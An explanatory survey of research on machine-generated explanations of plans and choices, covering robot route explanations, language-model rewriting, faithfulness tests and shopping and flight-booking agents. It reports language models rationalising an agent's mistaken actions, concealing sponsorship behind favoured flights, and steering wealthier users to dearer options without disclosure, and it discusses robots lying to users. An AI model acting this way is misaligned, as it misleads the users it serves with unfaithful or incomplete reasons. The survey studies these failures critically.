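In a laboratory version of a factory job, a robot and a person inspected 12 metal computer-drive cases on a tray. The robot left any case it wasn't confident about to the person. The researchers recorded 18 runs and compared every run with every other, which gave 153 pairs. They defined cost as the number of times the robot was in doubt.

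They also added a new kind of fact, whether a run was typical. For each quality, the program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68 per cent of the runs. A run is typical if its cost, duration and number of tasks all fall inside their ranges. This could help a supervisor, who may care more about which of two runs was unusual than about how they differ.

In one example, the original text reports each quality of plans X and Y in one sentence and its value in another. The rewritten version, which contains no errors, begins "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", then gives the figures and adds that X is typical and Y isn't.

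Very little guarantees this accuracy. The model receives ACXON's text along with an instruction to make it shorter, use easier language and keep the meaning. No program compares the new version with the graph before the user sees it. The evaluation therefore has to show whether the instruction was enough:

| Level | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity to original |
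|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

The Flesch reading-ease score is higher for texts with short words and short sentences. The improvement was large at levels 2 and 3, while at level 1 there was little to improve. When the researchers then asked the model for even shorter explanations, those at level 3 again shrank by about half, to 61 words, and remained just as easy to read.

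The last column is supposed to measure soundness, meaning that the rewriting has preserved the facts. It uses cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in the two texts. If word *i* appears *aᵢ* times in the original and *bᵢ* times in the new version, then

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The score is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no words. The researchers left out very common words such as "and" and "the". They take scores above 0.7 as evidence that the explanations kept their meaning.

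This measure can't support that conclusion. "The short corridor is riskier than the long corridor" and "The long corridor is riskier than the short corridor" contain the same words, so they get a perfect score of 1 even though they contradict each other. An accurate paraphrase in different words would score badly. The scores show that the model wrote about the same things as ACXON, but not whether it attached each cost to the right plan.

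A stricter test should be fairly easy to build because the original facts are already structured. A program could extract each comparison and number from the rewritten text and look it up in the graph. The researchers instead read through the explanations for anything unexpected and found one serious failure. For a pair whose original text ran to 4,876 words, the model produced 941 words of bullet points that covered nearly every difference and had a far worse reading-ease score than the original. They advise other users to inspect the output and adjust the instructions, which is sensible for a trial, but an engineer can't inspect explanations that a robot composes on the spot.

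### Asking about a plan in your own words

A language model can do more than rewrite a finished text. Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that also has to interpret the user's question. It handles problems where the user has more goals than any one plan can achieve, and it explains plans in terms of the conflicts between those goals.

In a small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so no plan can include both. Two definitions cover cases like this:

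- A **conflict** is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although removing any one of them would make the rest achievable. The conflict in the example consists of dinner and the match.
- A **correction** is a set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. The parent can drop dinner or drop the match.

Every correction must contain at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also clashed with the match, the parent could drop either the match alone or both dinner and shopping. This makes conflicts useful for contrastive explanations. When the user asks why the plan leaves out a goal, the foil is a plan that includes it, and the answer is which other goals that plan would have to leave out.

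The system handles a question as follows:

1. The parent asks how to find time to cook dinner.
2. A language model classifies this as a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner.
3. A separate program works out from the corrections that the match would have to go.
4. A language model words the answer, which is that the parent would need to cancel the match.

The same model does several jobs under different instructions. It can translate a new goal, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a logical formula the planner can use. It also suggests up to three questions at a time, a feature the researchers added after people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of questions.

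Two features help keep the answers accurate. Before answering a question that needs the explanation program, the system shows its interpretation of the question so the user can spot a misreading. The model that writes the answer receives the relevant conflicts and corrections, with instructions to use only those. As with the rewritten robot explanations, no program checks whether the answer follows them.

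### The study of 131 people

Fouilhé and colleagues compared this system with one that used templates. The 65 people in the template group chose from a fixed set of questions and received standard answers that listed all the relevant conflicts or corrections. The other 66 could type anything or click on a suggested question.

Participants planned an afternoon for a parent and two children, with 19 possible activities and 224 conflicts among them. Each activity was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a combination worth as many points as possible, with a bonus of up to £5 for a good score. The planner and the explainers had no access to the points, so they could help people see which activities clashed but not which were worth keeping. The best combination dropped six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points.

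| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the top score of 27 | 9 of 65 (13.8%) | 10 of 66 (15.2%) |
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The two groups did about equally well. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a trend towards better plans in fewer attempts with the language model, but the scores varied too much for the difference to be significant. The trend did not appear when they plotted scores against time.

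People with the language model asked half as many questions, but each question produced more queries to the explanation program. Many clicked on a suggestion that asked whether they could add any other goal to the current plan. The system answered by checking every remaining goal in turn, so an average of 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries. A template could offer the same question, so this part of the advantage may come from a well-chosen suggestion and owe little to the language model's fluency.

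The language-model group gave higher average ratings on every item in the questionnaire. The difference was significant for the two items on whether the explanations helped improve the plan and made the task less difficult. In that group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits of conversation build up with use. Alternatively, the most determined participants may have both typed more questions and planned more carefully.

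The study kept only people who had used the explanations at least once, so it can't show whether one version would discourage more people from using them at all. It also had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found this kind of explanation more effective than none.

The biggest gap is that Fouilhé and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were right. They left this for later work because it is hard to measure whether a summary is correct, so although people found the answers more helpful, it isn't known how many were true. They did review 100 questions by hand and found that the system had correctly identified the type and subject of 91. Most of the failures were unnecessary requests for clarification, or attempts to answer without consulting the explanation program when it was needed. In the second case the language model has no new facts to work from, although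 usually the user just had to ask again.

### Fluent accounts of bad readings and bad decisions

A language model can also repeat its facts accurately and still mislead. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested language models that narrate an agent's decisions as it makes them. The agent followed German electricity demand and adjusted generation every hour. It used *active inference*, a method in which an agent keeps an explicit estimate of the world's state, updates it with each observation, and picks actions that should keep the estimate accurate and bring about the outcomes the agent prefers.

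The estimate is a set of numbers, so researchers can read exactly what the agent believed. At each step, a language model received the old and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the action. It wrote one sentence explaining the action. Raval and colleagues tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini.

In the first test, they added 600 megawatts to every reading for ten hours. The agent gave each false reading only partial weight, but its estimate still drifted by as much as 490 megawatts, or 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations the three models wrote during those hours mentioned a discrepancy, called the readings suspicious or recommended a check. When a reading of 52,780 megawatts should have been 52,180, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

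That sentence is faithful, since the agent acted on the false reading, but it is useless to an operator who needs to know that a sensor has failed. The hospital robot's explanation would have the same problem if its map still showed trolleys that somebody had moved.

The test may have been too hard, though. The false readings were only about one and a half times the agent's normal error. Raval and colleagues didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected them, or whether the models would have detected a larger error. The models also received one step at a time, with instructions to focus on practical implications and not the mathematics.

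For the second test, the researchers picked 20 steps at which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, given what demand did next, even though its own calculations favoured the opposite direction. They presented each action to the models as the agent's deliberate choice and asked them to explain it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 mistakes, and Gemini justified 19. With so few cases, the difference between the models could easily be chance.

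The figures in these justifications were correct, but the models presented the mistakes as good judgement, such as caution about costs, smoothing out demand or following the forecast. They were given a forecast but no information about costs, so they seem to have added the cost reason themselves. A program that checked only the numbers would have accepted that reason.

The 80 to 95 per cent rate would probably be lower in a fairer test. Asking why the agent chose an action implies that it had a good reason, and the models were doing what the researchers asked. Raval and colleagues argue that real systems use instructions like these. They also admit that they have no record of how they selected the 20 cases and that they wrote down their exact definition of a wrong action only afterwards. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

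### Which checks might catch these errors

Raval and colleagues suggest several remedies but did not test them. For false readings, they suggest giving the language model a second estimate of demand from an independent source, showing it several recent steps, or asking it whether the new reading fits the earlier ones. For bad decisions, the instructions could have the language model judge whether the action was justified instead of asking it to justify the action. A second language model could also explain the same action, and a disagreement between the two explanations would be a warning.

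The first remedy to test is a contrastive explanation, in which the model must compare the chosen action with the next-best one. A planner with explicit costs can supply the figures. A model that has to report a cost of 17 for the chosen route and 23 for the alternative could still write a poor explanation, but it would be harder for it to defend a choice that scored worse. If the planner had mistakenly chosen the route with a cost of 23, the comparison would reveal the error even if the model wrote a justification for it.

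Designers can also give the language model less freedom. For instance, it could interpret the nurse's question while a template states the reasons and figures. This would keep much of the convenience, and in the 131-person study, template answers led to plans about as good as those made with the language model's answers. If designers want more natural answers, a program could compare every reason in the language model's draft with the planner's list of objectives and reject any that isn't there. This would remove the mention of sleeping patients from the robot's explanation, but the robot would have to check the corridor again to detect that the trolleys had gone.

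## Which alternatives and reasons can be left out without misleading

A program that rejects invented reasons can still accept an explanation that misleads by leaving something out. For example, a nurse who is told only that the long corridor crosses fewer private areas learns about a real objective but gets the wrong idea of the robot's priorities, because the robot would have chosen route A over route B even without that objective.

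When the planner's costs are available, a designer can often use simple arithmetic to check whether leaving out an alternative or reason would mislead. This is harder when the agent has misread some of its options or never considered them.

### The fewest reasons that settle the comparison

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) proposed that an explanation should contain just enough to prove that the recommended action is best. Its applications were advising students about courses and guiding people with dementia through washing their hands. In both, the value of an action is a sum of many terms, and few people would want to hear them all. The program looks for the smallest set of terms that makes the recommended action beat all the others even if every omitted term has its worst possible value.

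This standard is demanding. Suppose a route through the hospital can cross up to four private areas. A nurse who knows only A's time and collisions has to allow for a total as high as 12 + 2 + 12 = 26, which is worse than B's 23, so the robot would have to mention privacy as well.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use an easier standard, which compares the chosen option with one foil at a time. Let Δᵢ be the number of points by which the chosen option beats the foil on objective i, with a negative value if it loses. The disadvantages add up to

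d = Σ |Δᵢ|, over the objectives where Δᵢ < 0

A minimal sufficient explanation is then the smallest set M of advantages for which

Σ Δᵢ > d, over the objectives in M

A's advantages over B are 8 points for collisions and 3 for privacy, and its disadvantage is 5 points for time. Only the collision advantage is large enough to outweigh the time disadvantage on its own.

The method also selects which disadvantages to mention. The program removes the smallest advantage from M and lists the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest, which shows why M needed all its members. Here M contains only collisions, so removing them leaves nothing to outweigh, and the only disadvantage, time, is enough. The robot would say something like "I avoided the short corridor because of the collisions, although it is five minutes quicker", which is very close to the one-sentence answer it gave the nurse at the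 start.

Juozapaitis and colleagues designed this method for reinforcement learning. They replace the single combined reward with *reward decomposition*, in which the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. The agent adds up the estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest total, so the explainer can compare the same figures the agent used. A robot trained this way could report that turning left at a junction is expected to save time but cause more collisions. The figures are learned estimates and may be wrong. They also cover only a single turn and assume the robot follows its usual policy afterwards, so comparing two whole routes would take more work.

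### Taking a reason away

If a reason is sufficient, it would have been enough to justify the choice, but the choice may not have depended on it. To find out whether a factor was decisive, the program can set its weight to zero and see whether another route wins:

| Left out of the totals | A | B | C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 23 | 20 | A |
| Minutes | 5 | 16 | 2 | C |
| Collisions | 15 | 13 | 18 | B |
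| Private areas | 14 | 17 | 20 | A |

Collisions pass the test and privacy fails it, as one would expect from comparing A with B. The result for time is more surprising, because time counts against A in that comparison but is also the only reason the robot rejected C. A nurse who hears that the robot took a longer corridor to avoid collisions will probably think it tolerates delays. She wouldn't guess that it would have taken a different route if it had ignored travel time.

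The two tests are related. If removing an advantage would reverse the choice, the remaining advantages can't outweigh the disadvantages without it, so every sufficient explanation has to include it. The converse doesn't hold. Imagine a hospital with only routes A and B, where each private area counts for 7 points instead of 3. A's advantages over B are now 8 for collisions and 7 for privacy, against the same disadvantage of 5. Either advantage is sufficient, so neither is decisive:

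- without collisions, A wins by 19 to 21
- without privacy, A wins by 14 to 17
- without both, B wins by 7 to 12

The hospital could tell anxious visitors that the robot avoids collisions and tell patients that it respects their privacy. Both reasons are true, and either would have been enough to choose the route, so each group would be wrong to think that the route depended on the reason it heard. The explanation "Either avoiding collisions or respecting privacy would have been enough" is only slightly longer and avoids this problem. A program can find such cases by checking whether the choice changes when it removes factors in pairs as well as one at a time.

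These tests need no new planning when comparing two known routes. The table above is a less reliable account of the whole choice because it considers only three routes. If collisions were left out of the total, the planner might find a fourth route that beats B, so a full test requires running the planner again for each factor removed.

Setting a weight to zero is also a blunt test. Hardly anyone thinks that collisions don't matter at all, and a nurse is more likely to disagree about how much they matter. It helps to know how far each weight could move, with the others fixed, before the robot took another route:

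| Objective | Present weight | A is best if the weight is | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1 | between 0.5 and 2.2 | C below, B above |
| Collisions | 20 | above 5 | B |
| Private areas | 3 | below 6 | C |

The hospital could cut the collision weight by almost three-quarters without changing the route, but if it more than doubled the weight on private areas, the robot would switch to C. Privacy looked like the least important factor in the removal test because that test only shows the effect of lowering a weight, and a patient who complains about robots in private areas wants the privacy weight raised.

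### The route that the nurse never hears about

An explanation that mentions only B does no harm if the nurse just wants to know why the robot didn't take the short corridor. But it may do a lot of harm if she is deciding whether to overrule the robot, because it leaves out C, which is the better route for anyone who would accept a delay of more than six minutes to keep the robot out of a private area.

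The robot doesn't know what the nurse would accept, but it can give her the threshold: "There is also a route that avoids private areas completely, if that is worth six more minutes to you." She can answer this without hearing about weights of 3 and 20. She also learns that the robot chose not to spend the six minutes, which she might otherwise hear only from a patient.

This suggests that a program can leave out a route if it wouldn't be best under any weights that the people affected might reasonably hold. The program can leave out the 13-minute route that A dominates, unless somebody asks about it, because no positive weights would make that route best. It can leave out C only if nobody at the hospital would wait more than six minutes to avoid the intrusion. Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the managers who want quick deliveries may accept a narrower range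 than the patients would.

Sukkerd and colleagues' search for non-dominated alternatives finds C without any such judgement, because it looks for an improvement on each objective. But the explanation is longer, and the number of alternatives grows with the number of objectives. A robot with ten objectives would need a test like this one to keep its answer to a sentence or two.

### Foils that are too weak or too similar

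An explainer that chooses its own foils (the alternatives it compares the plan with) can make almost any plan look good. "I took the long corridor rather than going round by the car park, which takes 40 minutes" could be accurate, but many bad routes would also look good compared with the car park route. Leaving out dominated routes removes foils like this one.

Near-duplicates are harder to exclude. Route D, a near-copy of A that saves half a minute but adds 0.03 expected collisions, isn't dominated, and its total is 17.1 against A's 17. If the weight on collisions fell from 20 to 16, D would become the best route, while B would still be far behind. A program that listed the closest competitors first would begin with D, and the nurse would learn very little from it, so the list needs some variety as well as close competitors.

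Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, built variety into the planner itself, using the same sort of labels that Myers later used to compare finished plans. They wanted between two and five plans, on the grounds that a user would generally consider only a few at a time. They score each plan on several criteria, scaled from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two plans as

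distance = √ Σ (score of the first plan − score of the second plan)²

with one term in the sum for each criterion. Suppose 0 is the best value among the hospital's routes and 1 the worst. A is then 0.09 from D, 0.74 from C and 1.21 from B. The average distance between the plans in a set, which Myers and Lee call its dispersion, is 1.23 for A, B and C but only 0.81 for A, B and D. On this measure, C deserves the place more than D does.

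To get two travel plans that differ in affordability and speed, their program divides each scale in half and gives each plan a randomly chosen half of each scale as a target. One trip's targets might be cheap and slow, and the other's expensive and quick. The planner treats these targets as preferences, so it can depart from them if it has to. This avoids generating thousands of plans and then searching for a varied set, which would be slow. Users can choose which scales to vary. For example, a traveller on a budget might want a range of prices, and a business traveller might want to see which trips earn more frequent-flier points.

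Myers and Lee compared three versions of this method with a planner that chose at random. For each version, they generated 100 sets of every size from two to nine plans and scored the plans on cost, time and distance travelled. In sets of two to six plans, their method did significantly better on dispersion. It also did better on what they call proximity, the average distance from any point in the space of possible scores to the nearest plan in the set. A set that does well on proximity represents the whole range of options, not only the extremes.

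The method gives people starting points to refine, and an explainer would need to adapt it. Because it assigns the halves at random, it may call for one trip that is cheap and quick and another that is expensive and slow, which would be useless as a foil. Dispersion has a similar fault, since the 40-minute trip round the car park is further from A than any sensible route. A program could avoid both problems by removing dominated plans first and then looking for variety among the rest.

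Variety also depends on what the program counts as a difference. Many planners measure the similarity of two plans by dividing the number of actions they share by the number that appear in either. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives examples where this measure works badly. In one, two plans move crates between depots in the same 15 steps, except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine of the steps name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 different actions and get a similarity of 0.25, where 1 means identical. Two other plans score 1 because they consist of the same actions, even though they deliver the crates in a different order.

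Abdelwahed and colleagues propose comparing the order and timing with which plans achieve their goals. This measure gives the two truck plans a similarity of 1 and separates the plans with different delivery orders. But they judge the measure by their own sense of which plans are alike, which varies between examples. They regard a change in delivery order as a real difference, yet they see two satellite plans as similar even though the plans photograph a star and another object in opposite orders. Which differences matter surely depends on why someone is asking. Swapping trucks matters, for example, if only one of them is refrigerated. For explaining a choice, it seems safer to measure how plans differ on the planner's objectives, since the choice depended on them.

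### Options that the agent misread or never opened

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner knows all its options and their costs. A language-model agent that shops online or recommends a route may have misunderstood the list of options or opened only some of the pages. It can't honestly claim to have considered and rejected options it missed.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give a mathematical model of an adviser that misunderstands which options it has been given. A user offers a menu S, but the adviser interprets it as a different menu, I(S), and recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. It may therefore ignore some of the real options or recommend something that isn't on the user's menu. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the adviser interprets "economics" so broadly that it recommends an article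 from a political science journal.

One of their examples is easy to translate into routes. Suppose an adviser prefers A to B and B to C, but it mistakes A for B, B for C, and C for A:

| Routes on offer | What the adviser understands | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A |
| A and B | B and C | B |
| B and C | C and A | A |
| A and C | B and A | A |
| A, B and C | A, B and C | A |

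A user would notice the four of the seven recommendations that aren't on the menu. The choice between A and B is the dangerous case, because the adviser recommends B, which is on offer, even though it prefers A. If the user asks why, it could sincerely explain why it prefers B to C, when C was never an option. Its recommendations follow a single order of preference on the menus as it understands them, so its only error is in how it reads them.

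Filtering out impossible recommendations would solve only part of the problem. Kops and Tsakas prove that if a user knows only that the adviser always picks something from the menu, the user can't infer anything about its preferences from its picks, because it might have looked at only one option each time. An adviser that says "I recommend A" may therefore have no opinion of B and C.

They also prove that, under three conditions, an adviser's picks show that it considered every option and reveal its full order of preference. The picks must always be on the menu. They must never contradict each other, as they would if the adviser chose A when B was available and then B when A was available. Finally, adding options to a menu must never make the adviser overlook one that it would otherwise have considered. To check this completely, the user would need a recommendation from every possible menu,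 which means 7 menus for three options and 1,023 for ten.

The assumption about adding options is also doubtful for real agents, because they may overlook some options in a longer list. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models to data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people do. They were less likely to inspect listings lower down the page, though position affected them less than it affects people. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. An agent could therefore miss a product on a long page that it would have opened on a short one. When the agents chose a product, position mattered mainly if the models used less reasoning effort. More effort reduced the disadvantage of the middle listings for every model that had shown it.

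An agent can also open the right listing and miss the fact that matters. Market Business News reports another experiment by the same two researchers, in a working paper that has not been through peer review. Eight language models had to choose between coffee products, and they had to request each piece of information separately. The researchers varied the wording of the goal and whether each request carried a simulated charge of $10. The models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in these shares of sessions:

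| | Free requests | $10 a request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal names the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |
| Goal is vaguer | 89% | 29% |

With the vague goal and the charge, the models often didn't ask how much the package weighed. They also often skipped the cents, which the experiment listed separately from the dollars. Even when the price was a single field, they could still leave out the weight.

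The drop to 29 per cent may reflect reasonable judgement, since spending $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee would probably cost more than it saved, and the goal didn't say that weight mattered. But the agent's explanation can still mislead. Suppose one bag costs $8 and holds 250 grams, and another costs $12 and holds 500 grams. An agent that never looked at the weights might choose the first and explain that it was cheaper. That is true of the sticker price and may be the agent's real reason, but the shopper pays a third more per gram without knowing that the agent didn't check the weights. "I compared the prices but not the sizes" would warn the shopper in eight words. A program could write that sentence from the record of what the agent requested, without relying on the agent's memory.

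That record would not catch every mistake, since an agent can open a page and still get its contents wrong. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer in settings whose incentives conflict with the user's. In 23 episodes, an agent found the best product for the user and then ruled it out because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact that mattered. Most often it confused the list price with the price the user would pay. These episodes came from 19 combinations of model, task and conditions. In 13 of those combinations, the same agent got the fact right on another attempt and succeeded.

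*CAVEAT* separately tested drip pricing, in which part of the price appears late. The search results showed the true price of a basic version of a product, and only the product's page showed the price of the version the user had asked for. GPT-5.6-Terra-low made a worse purchase than it could have in 35 of 60 episodes, and each time it bought the product with the delayed price. If such an agent explains that it rejected a rival for being more expensive, it may be reporting its reasoning accurately. A shopper can catch the mistake only if the explanation includes the two prices the agent compared, so these are among the last details a summary should drop.

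### False explanations that make the plan look best

Leaving a fact out is different from stating a false one, but some methods for generating explanations can easily slide from one to the other. Model reconciliation, the search for the fewest corrections that would bring the user round to the planner's choice, still works if the corrections don't have to be true, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) point out in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*

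Suppose a nurse believes that the short corridor is clear. The robot could truthfully tell her about the trolleys, or falsely tell her that the corridor is closed for cleaning. If she believes it, either statement makes A look like the right choice. A search that allows both true and false corrections still includes every true explanation, so its shortest result is never longer than the shortest true one, and it may be shorter. For example, if the nurse has two mistaken beliefs, the truth might take two corrections, while "the corridor is closed" would be enough on its own. Designers who judge explanations by their length and by whether users accept the plan can therefore end up rewarding false ones.

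In a companion paper, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider whether it could ever be acceptable for a machine to mislead a human teammate for the good of the whole team. They compare this with the long-running debate over whether a doctor may hide the truth from a patient for the patient's own good. They treat the question as unresolved and don't claim that such lies are generally acceptable.

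Even an emergency, the strongest case for lying, justifies only a delay in explaining. If a robot is carrying adrenaline and a nurse blocks its way, an argument could delay the drug long enough for a patient to die, and a short lie might get the robot moving sooner. But "This is urgent, I'll explain later" is just as short and is true.

The robot also differs from a doctor in ways that weaken the comparison. Colleagues and regulators can hold a doctor to account for deceiving a patient, and the doctor knows a good deal about the patient. The robot has only a model of what the nurse believes, which may be wrong, and a plan that is best only according to its own map. If that map is out of date, the nurse can correct it only if the robot's explanation is true.

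A false belief can also affect decisions other than the one that prompted it. A nurse who thinks the corridor is closed may send a patient's bed the long way round, or tell her colleagues to avoid the corridor for the rest of the shift. Simplifications that nobody would call lies can also mislead. "The short corridor is blocked" is a natural way to summarise a corridor full of trolleys, and it's good enough if the nurse only wants to know where the robot went. But if she is about to run down that corridor herself, she would wrongly conclude that she can't get past the trolleys.

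## Whether a language-model agent's stated reason is the one it acted on

A language model that both chooses a robot's route and explains the choice usually leaves no table of route scores to check the explanation against. It may have compared the routes by travel time and collisions, or it may have taken the first one on the list. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more text, which can be plausible without being faithful to how it made the choice.

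Researchers therefore test these explanations by experiment. They change one factor they suspect influences the choice, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions that factor. This resembles setting one of a planner's weights to zero, except that the researcher changes what the agent reads rather than its arithmetic.

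Suppose the hospital replaces its planner with a language model, and the message describing the routes mentions that the hospital's director is visiting the short corridor. The agent takes route A and explains that it wanted to avoid collisions. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so an engineer runs the task 100 times with the line about the director and 100 times without it. If the agent takes A 90 times with the line and 50 times without, the line accounts for about 40 of the 90 choices. If none of the 90 explanations mentions the director, roughly 40 of them leave out something that decided the choice.

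The engineer can't tell which 40 runs these were. In the other 50, the agent would presumably have taken A anyway, and collisions may have been the whole reason. So the test measures how far people can trust an agent's explanations in general, but it can't show that any particular one is false. It also detects only factors that someone thought to change.

### Sponsored flights

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The models' instructions, hidden from the customer, encouraged them to favour certain sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain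 the results.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. The rates for five of the newer ones were:

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

In a separate experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, the replies that did so left out the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases and the price in 21 per cent. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a program that only checked facts would have passed these replies.

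How often a model recommended sponsored flights was a poor guide to how often it disclosed the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus had one of the lowest rates of recommending the sponsored flight, and it almost never described that flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted. Yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it concealed the sponsorship 95 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights much more strongly but concealed the sponsorship in little more than a third of its replies.

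The travel blogger Gary Leff, in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were only following instructions. He adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, particularly on the route tested, a one-stop economy journey from New York to Mumbai. He has a point about price, because the sponsored flight was always more expensive, and a model that took a high fare as a sign of quality would also have recommended it. Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1 and 20 per cent, and many models' recommendations barely changed, though some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they could hardly have recommended it more.

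Following instructions doesn't excuse an incomplete explanation, though. If a model recommends a flight because its instructions favour the airline, a rationale that covers only the flight's merits omits a reason for the choice. Leff notes that the customers never asked about sponsorship, but a customer can hardly ask about an instruction she hasn't seen. Some models also didn't follow their instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer.

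In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. When customers first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent on average for the downloadable models, and from 53 per cent to zero for the OpenAI models. Writing out the comparison before choosing seems to change the choice. A customer who asks "why this flight?" only after the recommendation gets a defence of a choice that the table would probably have prevented.

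### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

An agent can also act on a factor that its instructions don't mention. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested 13 models on recommending flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. It used 32 invented users, all named Alex, who differed in five ways: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once, so each wealthy Alex had a poorer counterpart who was otherwise identical. Both made the same request, and the agent searched the same 200 options for each. It could look up the user's profile or read the user's emails, then gave five recommendations with a reason for each.

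Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended dearer options to the wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. To find out which information was responsible, the researchers hid one part of the profile at a time. This is how much more the recommended flights cost, on average, for wealthier users than for poorer ones:

| Hidden from the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
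|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $198 | $177 | $107 |
| Finances | $4 | $17 | −$11 |
| Employment | $224 | $197 | $117 |
| Health | $176 | $155 | $92 |

Users' finances clearly drove the gap, so an honest explanation of these recommendations would have to mention them. The agents could also infer a user's finances without a profile. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a gap of $248 after opening just two emails. When the agents could see only the subject lines, which were the same for both kinds of user, none of the 13 models produced a significant gap.

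Recommending a more expensive flight to a wealthier user may be good service when the request is open, such as "find me a flight", since wealthier people often want more comfort. It is much harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. For that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthier users and $128 to the poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpret "cheapest" in relation to what the user can afford. Setting a fixed limit, such as "under $200", nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models.

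The study provides less evidence about the reasons the agents gave. Priyanshu and colleagues report that even when a wealthy user had asked for the cheapest option, the agents rarely acknowledged weighing price against other factors. They usually offered the more expensive flight without disclosing that a cheaper one existed or that the user's apparent wealth had influenced the choice. The researchers give no percentage for this, so the result can't be compared with the 65 per cent in the sponsorship study.

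These omissions would be hard to spot even in a careful rationale. In one case, a user named Alex asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago, and the agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket although a $91 economy ticket was available. If the agent had explained that business class is more comfortable, the explanation would have been true, but equally true for the poorer version of Alex. Alex's wealth changed how much comfort counted, so the rationale would name a planning objective but leave out its weight. A contrastive explanation could include the assumption behind that weight: "I assumed you would pay $510 more for business class, because your emails suggest that you can afford it." Alex could then correct the agent.

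### From reasons to a decision, and from the decision to an action

The travel studies look for factors missing from the stated reasons. Another approach is to take the stated reasons at face value and check whether the choice follows from them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, does this with language models that play poker, and considers separately whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches the decision it stated.

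For the main test, Wang had the agents write down four things before each move: their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule, and a decision. Pot odds are the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot:

pot odds = chips needed to stay in / (chips in the pot + chips needed to stay in)

If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.17. Under the rule, a player should fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

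| Share of decisions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The decision contradicts the agent's own figures and rule | 11.3% | 3.1% |
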